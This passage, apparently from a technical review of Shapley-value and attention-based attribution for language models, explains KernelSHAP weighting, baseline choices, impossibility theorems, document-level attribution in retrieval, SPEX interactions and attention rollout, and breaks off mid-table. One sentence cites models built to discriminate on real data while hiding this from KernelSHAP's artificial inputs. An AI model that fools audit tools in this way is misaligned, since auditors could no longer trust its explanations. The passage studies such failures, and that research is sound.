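where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty group and for the full set, so the fitted model must match the real one exactly in both cases. In the library example this forces φ₀ to be 0.1 and the other three scores to add up to 0.8. The remaining six groups all have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The unweighted regression in the previous section gave the same three coefficients, but its predictions were wrong both with no passages and with all of them.

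With more features, very small and very large groups get much more weight than those in between. For 20 features, a group of one has a weight of 0.05 and a group of ten has a weight of about 0.000001. Together, the 184,756 groups of ten have less than a fifth of the total weight of the 20 groups of one. LIME, by contrast, gives high weight only to texts close to the original.

The difference matters when evidence is duplicated. If five passages state the year, an unweighted regression gives each a coefficient of 0.05, a total of 0.25, although the gain is 0.8. Their Shapley values are 0.16 each, which adds up to 0.8. The number of groups doubles with every added feature, so in practice KernelSHAP samples them and its results are estimates.

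### Substitutes and complements

Now suppose the model needs both A and B to answer, as in the architect example. The probability is 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise, and passage C is still irrelevant.

| | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley values of A, B and C | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
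| Interaction of A and B | −0.8 | +0.8 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases. The first passage added is credited with the 0.8 when either passage is enough, and the second is credited with it when both are needed. Each passage is added first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so its average is 0.4 in both cases.

The pairwise interaction in the last row separates the two cases. It is the part of the effect that belongs to A and B together:

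interaction = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

This gives 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 for the substitutes and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 for the complements. In the proof of uniqueness, this is the bonus that A and B share equally, and the resulting scores no longer show whether it was positive or negative. The sign is often what an investigator most needs to know, because deleting A alone changes nothing for the substitutes but loses the answer for the complements. A's Shapley value is 0.4 in both cases, so it cannot be used to predict which will happen.

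*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a more general result. It covers any game in which every group's payoff is 1 or 0 and adding a player never lowers the payoff. Such a game always has the same Shapley values as a second game, in which a group's payoff is 1 if it includes at least one member of every group with a payoff of 1 in the first game, and 0 otherwise. "A or B" and "A and B" are the simplest such pair.

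Many other games share Shapley values too, because three scores can't preserve all the information in eight payoffs. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) shows that this also affects rankings. In the paper, players are added in some order, and the order is judged by how quickly the payoff rises. With three or more players, a game can be changed so that a different kind of order becomes best while every Shapley value stays the same.

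Kumar and colleagues make a related objection using an example from philosophy. A beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle with both mutations grows long wings, the temperature seems a better explanation than either mutation, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the outcome additively among the three causes conflicts with this kind of explanation. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The temperature therefore ranks first, as it does in the philosophers' explanation, but a value of 2/3 doesn't show that it was necessary.

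### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

The axioms determine one set of scores for a given game, but the investigator has to define the game by choosing the players and the payoff for every group of them. For a prompt, this means choosing the units, the baseline and the target score.

Adding a duplicate player can change the other players' scores. Suppose the retriever returns passage B twice. Three passages now state the year, and each gets a third of 0.8, or about 0.27. A's score has fallen from 0.4, though neither A nor the model's answer has changed. If the investigator counts the two copies of B as one player, A's score returns to 0.4. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about a dataset with two identical columns, one of which is a sensitive characteristic. Two fairness audits of the same model could give different results just because one left out the duplicate.

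Deciding what "absent" means has caused the most debate. Most models can't run with features missing, so something has to take their place. There are three common choices:

| Version | What replaces an absent feature | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A fixed value chosen by the investigator | 0 | 24 |
| Marginal | Values drawn from the data, ignoring the features that are present | 0 | 22.5 |
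| Conditional | Values drawn from cases that match the features that are present | 11.25 | 11.25 |

The scores in the table are for an example from Sundararajan and Najmi. A model takes two features, x and y, and returns y², so its output doesn't depend on x. In nearly all of the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is 2.5. In one very rare case, both features are 5 and the output is 25. For the baseline version, I set both features to 1, which gives an output of 1.

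The conditional version gives x half of the credit because x is 5 only in the rare case where y is also 5, so knowing that x is 5 is enough to work out that the output is 25. The other two versions give x nothing because changing x never changes the output. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same pattern in a real model that predicted the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The model ignored seven of them, but the conditional version gave those seven non-zero scores.

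Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, then assumed that features were independent to compute it. KernelSHAP therefore produces marginal scores in practice. If features are strongly related, the marginal version feeds the model combinations that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Replacing the third value while keeping the others creates an impossible row, and the model's output for that row may have little to do with anything it learned. They also cite researchers who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP used.

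Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because the conditional version has its own problems. It requires a model of how all the features are related, and it can credit features that the model being explained never uses. Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as having become standard. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also favours it, arguing that the other versions put too much emphasis on the model's algebra and too little on the data's statistics.

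Sundararajan and Najmi favour the baseline version. They add two requirements that apply to the model itself. Changing a feature's unit of measurement must not affect its score, and if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Only the baseline version satisfies both of these as well as linearity, symmetry and the null-player axiom. But the theorem assumes that a baseline has already been chosen, and they acknowledge that there may be no compelling reason to choose one over another.

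The dilemma is less serious once the investigator has a specific question. An investigator who wants to know whether a model uses an applicant's postcode should choose the baseline or marginal version. One who suspects that the postcode is a proxy for race may want the conditional version, because it can reveal indirect relationships. Deleting a passage of text or replacing it with a mask token is a baseline version. Having another language model fill the gap with words that fit the surrounding text is closer to the conditional version. These two approaches can give different Shapley values for the same prompt, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't help choose between them.

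### Predicting what happens when an input changes

Increasing a feature that has a positive Shapley value can lower the output, although people often read a positive score as a sign that it would raise it. Kumar and colleagues show this with a model of a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the feature's Shapley value at that point is 2. But 2 is also the highest output the model can give, so any change in x would lower it.

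*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that this kind of failure is general. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients on the way from a baseline to the input.

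The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that some of the baseline data lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a wide range of simple behaviours further away, which is true of ordinary neural networks.

Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two claims about the model near the input, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. The test's specificity is the probability that it correctly keeps the first claim when that claim is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it correctly rejects the first claim when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the claim. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. The theorem states that, for any test based only on the scores,

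specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no such test is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

When a model has a single feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline data. Suppose two models have the same output at the input, but one is rising there and the other is falling. We can adjust their outputs far from the input to make their averages equal, which gives them the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

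Two common inferences are therefore unsafe. A positive score does not establish that raising the feature would raise the output, which matters to someone deciding how to get a loan approved. Someone checking whether a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray also cannot take a score of zero as proof that the model is insensitive to it. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made this second inference, treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having had no effect on patients' survival.

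Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether models trained on real data behave better than this worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores had predicted the change in the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images. The image results are weaker evidence against Shapley values, because the software estimated those values by blocking out groups of pixels, while the test changed single pixels.

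If the model is linear, the scores do show how it responds to changes. For very small changes, the gradient is reliable even where SHAP is not. For larger changes, the investigator can test them by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the output can't change faster than the features do. The theorem also doesn't apply to using Shapley values to divide up a gain that has already been measured, since that requires no prediction about a new input.

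The theorem does not directly cover passages that are either present or absent, because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values. But a score of zero can mislead there too. Suppose a prompt contains two passages about the library. Passage D lists two possible years from the records, and passage E gives the correct one. The probability of the correct year is 0.1 with neither passage and 0.9 with E alone, but the model hedges whenever D is present, so the probability is 0.5 with D, with or without E. D adds 0.4 if it comes first and subtracts 0.4 if it comes after E, so its Shapley value is zero, while E's is 0.4. Yet deleting D from the full prompt raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and deleting E changes nothing.

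### Logically irrelevant features

The same example illustrates an objection from Marques-Silva and Huang, who study explanation through formal logic. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) looks for the smallest sets of features that guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets and irrelevant otherwise. In the two-passage prompt, the presence of D guarantees a probability of 0.5 whether or not E is there. D is therefore relevant and E irrelevant, but E gets all the credit.

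Marques-Silva and Huang give the example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. Its one irrelevant feature has a Shapley value of 0.17, while the three relevant ones have −0.12 each, so it has the largest score in absolute terms. They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no variables to find out how common such cases are. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. An irrelevant feature came first in 1.9% of them.

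Those percentages count a function if the problem occurs for even one of its 16 possible inputs, so they are higher than the rate for individual explanations. Over all combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one about 10% of the time and came first about 0.2% of the time. The functions also include every mathematical possibility, and nobody would train a model to compute most of them. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can occur with any number of variables.

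Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that Shapley values were fundamentally flawed as explanations. A year later, in their paper with Létoffé, they attributed the flaws solely to the game. The standard game assigns each group of features the model's average output when those features are fixed. Létoffé and colleagues propose a game that assigns a group 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature's Shapley value in this game is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. In the two-passage prompt, D's Shapley value is now 1 and E's is 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the same approach.

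The original scores were not mistaken, because E does raise the probability by 0.8 when it is added to an empty prompt. The standard game counts this increase, while the new game counts only guarantees. Which is better depends on whether the investigator wants to know what contributed to the output on average or what was enough to fix it. Létoffé and colleagues also prove that the new scores can be harder to compute. For some kinds of classifier, the standard scores can be computed quickly but computing the new ones is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known.

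The new game also doesn't distinguish substitutes from complements. In the library example, it gives A and B 0.5 each whether either passage alone is enough or both are necessary.

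## What happens when Shapley attribution is applied to generated text?

Shapley values are easiest to apply when a model returns a single number. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies them to FinBERT, a model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence about strong earnings for the quarter scores about 0.94, and a neutral version scores about −0.04. The Shapley values divide the difference of 0.98 into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter".

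A language model answers a question with text, which may vary between runs. Before computing Shapley values for an answer, one has to choose the players, the score to attribute, how to handle randomness and how much computation to allow.

### Four choices

The players can be units of text of any size, from tokens to whole documents. Exact Shapley values require one model run per subset of players, and n players form 2ⁿ subsets. At one second per run, ten documents take 17 minutes (1,024 subsets) and twenty take 12 days (1,048,576 subsets). A prompt of 200 tokens has about 10⁶⁰ subsets, so computing exact values at the token level is infeasible.

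The target score can be the log-probability of the original answer, which requires no random sampling. It can also be the similarity between the original answer and a newly generated one, which MExGen uses for systems that return only text. Similarity scores depend on the measure, and an answer that repeats the original wording but gives the wrong year may score higher than a reworded answer that gives the right year.

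If the model samples its tokens, generating a new answer from the same subset of the prompt can produce a different payoff each time. The investigator has to decide whether to use one answer, average the payoffs from several or turn sampling off.

The last choice is how many times to run the model. TextGenSHAP, which Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) designed for questions about long documents, was an early attempt to reduce the computation. Like MExGen, it divides only the high-scoring units, going from documents to sentences to words. It also keeps a tree of the answers already generated. For each altered prompt, the model checks in one pass whether its answer is in the tree, and generates token by token only if it is not. This cut the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes, and document-level explanations took seconds.

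### Do the axioms survive random answers?

The uniqueness theorem assumes that each group of players has one fixed payoff. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines what happens when a group's payoff can vary. It compares four ways of computing the scores and checks three of the axioms for each. It leaves out additivity because it never combines games.

| Implementation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls for 10 features |
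|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer every time a subset comes up | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| One stored answer per subset | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of 3 features | No | No | Yes | Up to 64 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

The last two call counts assume that the program reuses answers where it can.

Efficiency fails in the first row because the same subset enters the calculation more than once. With two passages, the scores are

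φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

φ(B) = ½ [v(B) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(A)]

When we add the two scores, v(A) appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If its value is the same both times, it cancels, and so does v(B), leaving v(A, B) − v(∅). But if the model writes a new answer each time, v(A) might be 0.9 in the first line and 0.7 in the second. The sum of the scores is then 0.1 too high, even if every other payoff stays the same.

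Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores efficiency and, in this example, cuts the number of calls by nine tenths. However, Naudot and colleagues point out that the explanation may then make the model look less random than it is. A second run with an empty store could give different scores, and the user could not tell this from the first set.

The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player are also weaker than they look, because Naudot and colleagues state both properties conditionally. A feature scores zero, for example, if the measured payoff never changes when it joins. When answers are random, adding even an irrelevant passage will usually change the measured payoff a little, because the subsets with and without it are separate draws. The bus timetable in the library example could therefore get a small positive or negative score, even if the answers are stored.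 Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise, and storing those averages also preserves efficiency, but with ten features, five answers per subset requires 5,120 calls.

The sliding window method makes fewer model calls by computing Shapley values only among neighbouring features and leaving everything outside the window in the prompt. Each feature's final score is its average over the windows that contain it. With a window of two, the library passages in the order A, B, C score 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A and B contain the same information, but B scores half as much because it also belongs to a window in which A is always present. In the order A, C, B, all three passages score zero because the method never removes A and B together. It can therefore miss duplicated evidence completely if the copies are not next to each other.

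Naudot and colleagues also tried the four implementations on GPT-4.1 mini. Each prompt listed 4 to 10 symptoms of a hypothetical patient and asked for the most likely disease. Each symptom was a player, and the payoff was the similarity between the embeddings of the new answer and the original one. They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to a low 0.2. They treated the scores from the first implementation as the gold standard and measured how closely the others matched them.

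As the number of symptoms changed, similarity to the gold standard was most stable for the stored-answer version, less stable for a window of three, and least stable for leave-one-out. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the gold standard and the stored-answer version, and roughly linearly for the other two methods. This is a small illustration with one model, and the gold standard was itself a noisy set of scores that violates the Shapley efficiency property. The comparison measures agreement with Shapley values, so it does not establish that any of the four explanations was faithful to the model.

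### Ten retrieved documents

Retrieved documents suit Shapley values because there are usually few of them and each is a natural unit. In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) used 100 questions from each of two datasets, one biomedical and one based on Wikipedia. Each question came with ten documents: five relevant, four on the same topic but unhelpful, and one irrelevant. The target score was the log-probability of the original answer. With ten documents, they could compute exact values from all 1,024 subsets, then test how well approximate methods reproduced them with 32, 64 or 100 runs.

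KernelSHAP, the regression method from the previous section, came closest to the exact values, and ContextCite was almost as close. Most methods identified the document with the highest exact value more than 80% of the time.

The researchers also looked for the documents whose joint removal did the most damage to the answer. They found the true worst set by trying every combination, then counted how many of its members each method had ranked at the top. For sets of three on the Wikipedia questions, the shares were:

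| Method | Runs | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| KernelSHAP | 32 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Picking three documents at random would score 0.3. A hundred runs did about as well as the 1,024 needed for exact values, so computing exact values for ten documents adds little on this test. Even 32 runs clearly beat leave-one-out. The exact values still missed between a fifth and a third of the most damaging documents, because they average over all subsets, while the test concerns one particular deletion from the full prompt.

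Nematov and colleagues attribute the misses to relationships between documents, which they say violate the Shapley axioms. That is a misunderstanding, since the axioms hold for any payoff, however much the documents interact. Interaction does make a single score per document harder to interpret.

To study this, they wrote 20 questions for each of three relationships, using invented places and people so that the models could not answer from memory. Each prompt began with two useful documents, followed by eight useless ones. The researchers then ran each question again with the two useful documents swapped.

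In the redundant case, both documents described the same traditional greeting, and whichever came first scored higher. Nematov and colleagues call this position bias, but in their example the answer also copied the first document's wording. The target score was the probability of that exact wording, so the first document may have deserved more credit. If the target had measured only the facts, the two documents' scores might have been closer.

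In the complementary case, each document described one of two functions of a magical loom. All the methods found both documents, but they scored one high and the other slightly lower, just as they had with the duplicates. A reader could not tell from the scores whether the documents were complementary or duplicates.

In the synergistic case, the question was how much the most popular actor on a planet earned. One document named the actor and the other gave that actor's salary. Every method gave much more credit to the salary document, whichever document came first, and the researchers concluded that the methods undervalue the document that links the question to the salary.

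The scores may instead have been accurate, and the researchers may have overestimated how much the model needed the first document. If each document had been useless alone, the two would have been interchangeable, and symmetry would have made their exact Shapley values equal. Unequal exact values mean that the salary document alone raised the probability of the answer more than the first document alone did. This is plausible, since the salary document contained the actor's name, the amount and a remark that the actor was among the highest earners, and the model could have guessed the rest.

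### Tokens or larger units?

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) introduced TokenSHAP, which treats each token or word in the prompt as a player. It alters the prompt by omitting tokens, has the model generate a new answer to each altered prompt, and compares that answer with the original by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. It always includes the prompts that omit exactly one token and adds a random sample of others. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent.

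That formula does not give Shapley values. If the program ran every subset, it would give the Banzhaf value, a related measure that weights all subsets equally. Both measures give A and B 0.4 each in the library example, but with five passages stating the year, each passage has a Banzhaf value of 0.05 and a Shapley value of 0.16. Banzhaf values also do not generally add up to the total gain.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether TokenSHAP gave them low scores. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words itself, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should produce almost no gap, so the test was probably noisy, and it is hard to say how large TokenSHAP's advantage was. Horovicz and Goldshmidt also acknowledge that TokenSHAP's scores can vary between runs.

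*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a different method despite the similar name, avoids the exponential computation that exact Shapley values normally require by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. For each token in the context, the program stores an embedding of the words that precede it in the sentence. To explain a token in the answer, it embeds the question and the answer so far, finds the most similar stored embedding, and predicts the token that followed it. The payoff is 1 if this prediction matches the token in the answer and 0 if not. For a nearest-neighbour predictor like this, a known shortcut gives exact Shapley values in time proportional to the length of the context.

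The values are exact and satisfy the axioms for the stand-in, but they explain the original model only if the two rely on the context in the same way. They can differ because a context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer. If a passage states that the library opened three years after 1945 and the model answers "1948", no token in the passage can get credit. If the model knew the year from training, a "1948" in the context could get credit even though the answer did not depend on it.

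The results fit this picture. On QuoteSum, a dataset where people had marked which passage each key phrase came from, TokenShapley found the right passage for 92.5% of examples with Llama 3. A method that compares the model's internal representations managed 83.9%. This is corroborative attribution, which rewards finding matching text. Xiao and colleagues also deleted the highest-scored sentences from news articles and measured how much the log-probability of the original model's summary fell:

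| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 64 runs | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| TokenShapley | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| ContextCite, 8 runs | 0.88 | 0.91 |

TokenShapley is useful for finding candidate sources quickly, but 64 runs of the real model were better at finding the sentences it depended on.

Larger units take less computation to score, and people may also find them easier to read. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP, which explains models that write or summarise code. When the task is to write code, a language model first splits the prompt into parts such as the main task, a restriction and the required output. When it is to summarise code, a parser splits the program into statements. The score again measures how closely a new output resembles the original. For code it uses CodeBLEU, which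 compares wording, syntax and data flow, and for summaries it uses BERTScore.

For code generation, FeatureSHAP needed about 7 altered prompts per example and TokenSHAP about 142. With GPT-4.1 nano, FeatureSHAP cost $0.002 on average and took about 15 seconds, compared with $0.015 and 51 seconds for TokenSHAP. But the experiments set the sampling ratio to zero, so FeatureSHAP used only prompts with one feature missing, which gives the same ranking as leave-one-out. The paper mentions computing exact Shapley values for prompts of up to 12 features, which could need 4,096 runs, but the reported call counts are far too low for that. If a prompt states the same requirement twice, this form of FeatureSHAP can rate both statements as unimportant.

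Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, for example one about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the cases where the output did not change. In one comparison, FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence an average share of 0.011, compared with 0.044 from TokenSHAP and 0.168 from random scoring. This test strongly favours leave-one-out, because removing the inserted sentence restores the original prompt, which produces the same output in every case they kept.

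They also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, mostly doctoral or master's students, with seven working in industry. Each participant rated six explanations from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and usefulness. The median was 4 for both, although one code-writing example had a median of 3 for faithfulness. The faithfulness question asked whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the output. Participants couldn't see what the model had relied on, so their answers measure plausibility. The usefulness ratings come closer to measuring what they were meant to, but the survey had no comparison group and did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well while overlooking the others.

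### Finding combinations

None of these scores shows how units interact. Measuring every combination would take too much computation, because 100 units form about 79 million combinations of up to five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem manageable by assuming that only a few combinations matter and that most of those contain few units.

In the example sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", scoring each word separately gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, which makes little sense for either word alone. SPEX instead gives a score to the pair.

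It does this by writing the payoff as a sum with one coefficient for every combination of units:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T)

where S is the set of units in the prompt, the sum runs over every combination T, and |S ∩ T| is the number of units they have in common. This is a Fourier transform for functions of present-or-absent units. In the library example, it needs only four non-zero coefficients:

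| Coefficient | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| No units | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A and B together | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The coefficients for A and B are the same in both columns, as are their Shapley values, but the sign of the last coefficient shows whether the evidence is duplicated or the model has to combine it. An investigator who has the full set of coefficients can also calculate the Shapley values from them, and so can use both.

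SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing every combination. It chooses which units to hide using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Each important combination leaves a distinctive pattern in the outputs, which a decoding algorithm uses to identify it. Kang and colleagues report that this works for inputs of about 1,000 units, while earlier interaction methods handled only around 20. For long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20% better than single-unit scores did.

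In one 128-sentence case, SPEX picked out the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer and identified them as a combination. In another, GPT-4o mini got an altered trolley problem wrong 92% of the time. The trolley was heading away from the people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever. SPEX found that the two uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was following the familiar version, though the interaction alone does not prove it.

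The main obstacle is the number of times the model must be run. According to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 units, while ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many for equally faithful explanations. ProxySPEX adds the assumption that important combinations are built from smaller important ones, so if A, B and C matter together, pairs such as A and B probably matter too. It runs the model on randomly masked prompts, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

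Butler and colleagues tested the assumption by taking the combinations with the largest effects and removing one unit from each. More than 80% of these smaller combinations also had effects among the largest. However, they measured this on only 20 samples, with a sentiment classifier and a model that matches images to captions, neither of which generates text. ProxySPEX also beat single-unit scores on two question-answering datasets with Llama models, which indirectly supports the assumption. ProxySPEX does worse when the assumption fails, for example if an output changes only when exactly one of two passages is present. SPEX can also fail if many combinations matter.

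Even a correct list of interactions may be hard to use, since both papers acknowledge that interactions take more effort to read than single scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the human annotations used to check SPEX were flat lists, so agreement with them is weak evidence that the interactions SPEX finds suit how people think. It also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

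### Why document-level scores are useful despite this

The best argument for these methods is that, apart from TokenShapley, they require only the ability to change a prompt and observe the result. So an outside auditor can use them on a closed model and apply the same procedure to two competing systems.

Document-level scores are also easy to check. If documents A and B have the highest scores, the investigator can run the prompt without A, without B and without both, leaving the other documents in place, and calculate their interaction as in the previous section. These three extra runs are enough to tell whether A and B duplicate each other or the model needs both. If answers vary randomly between runs, the investigator should repeat each run a few times, but even running the full prompt and the three altered ones ten times each takes only 40 runs.

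## What do attention weights show?

Attention visualisation displays numbers that the model computes while producing an answer, so it doesn't have to rerun the model on altered prompts as perturbation and Shapley methods do. Most language models are transformers, in which attention is the only step that moves information from one position in the text to another. Attention is therefore an obvious place to look for the inputs that influenced an answer.

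### One attention head

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head updates the vector at one position using the vectors at others. It multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind of information the position contains, and the value is the information it passes on.

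The head compares the query at position i with the key at each position j and turns the results into attention weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query, and the sum runs over every position m up to i, since an autoregressive model cannot use later tokens. This step, called softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. If there are two positions and their scaled scores are 1.39 and 0, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

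outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

An attention heat map shows the attention weights (the α's) but not the value vectors (the v's) they multiply. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and value vectors of length 0.1 and 2. The first position contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the second a vector of length 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The heat map would shade the first position four times as heavily, although it contributes only a fifth as much.

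In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector, after the head's output matrix has transformed it, instead of the weight alone. They tested this on 992 Wikipedia passages with BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words. BERT's heads often give large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. For that token, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors and the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. This could explain the earlier finding that changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

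BERT also discounted common words in a way that a heat map of its attention weights would not show. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length, while frequency and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06).

The length of a contribution still leaves out its direction. Two long contributions cancel if they point in opposite directions, and later layers may not use a contribution that survives. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure therefore better describes what goes into one head's output, but it doesn't establish what influenced the answer.

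### Many heads and a path around them

A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the vector already at that position. This addition, called a residual connection, lets a token's own information bypass attention. A feed-forward network with its own residual connection then transforms each position separately. Attention weights do not show the bypass or the feed-forward step.

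The number of attention maps is also a problem. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 maps for a single input. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model by current standards, produces 672.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, a tool for browsing these patterns. Its attention-head view prints the text twice, side by side, and draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to. A line's colour identifies the head, and its thickness represents the weight. A second view shows thumbnails of all the heads in a grid, with a row for each layer. The third view shows how individual entries in the queries and keys combine to produce a weight. None of the views shows value vectors, an addition Vig listed as future work.

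Some of the patterns are easy to interpret. In one GPT-2 head, each word attends to the word before it. Other heads pick out items in a list, or the words that an acronym stands for. Vig also gave GPT-2 two versions of a prompt about a doctor who asks a nurse a question. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". This could help someone looking for gender bias, but the head may have had little effect on what GPT-2 wrote next. An investigator would have to change the head and see whether the text changed.

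People who want a single heat map often average the weights over all heads and layers. This average counts every head equally, whether the head copies the answer from a document or contributes almost nothing to the output.

### Tracing information back through the layers

In the first layer, the vector at each position represents one token. In later layers, it also contains information that attention heads have added from other positions. An attention weight on the word "library" in layer 20 therefore applies to the vector at that position, which may by then include a date from three sentences earlier.

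Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Both begin by averaging the heads in each layer and adding the residual connection:

A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

where W is the matrix of attention weights and I is the identity matrix, which connects each position to itself. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer back to the first. The share that one input token gets is the sum over all paths leading to it, and each path counts as the product of the weights along it. Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow that could pass between an input token and a position in a higher layer. A single path can then carry only as much as its narrowest pipe.

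Take a model with two layers and three tokens. In the first layer, the second token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to itself, while the third token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the third token gives 0.9 to the second and 0.1 to itself. The scores for the third token's final vector are:

| Input token | Raw attention in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
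| First | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
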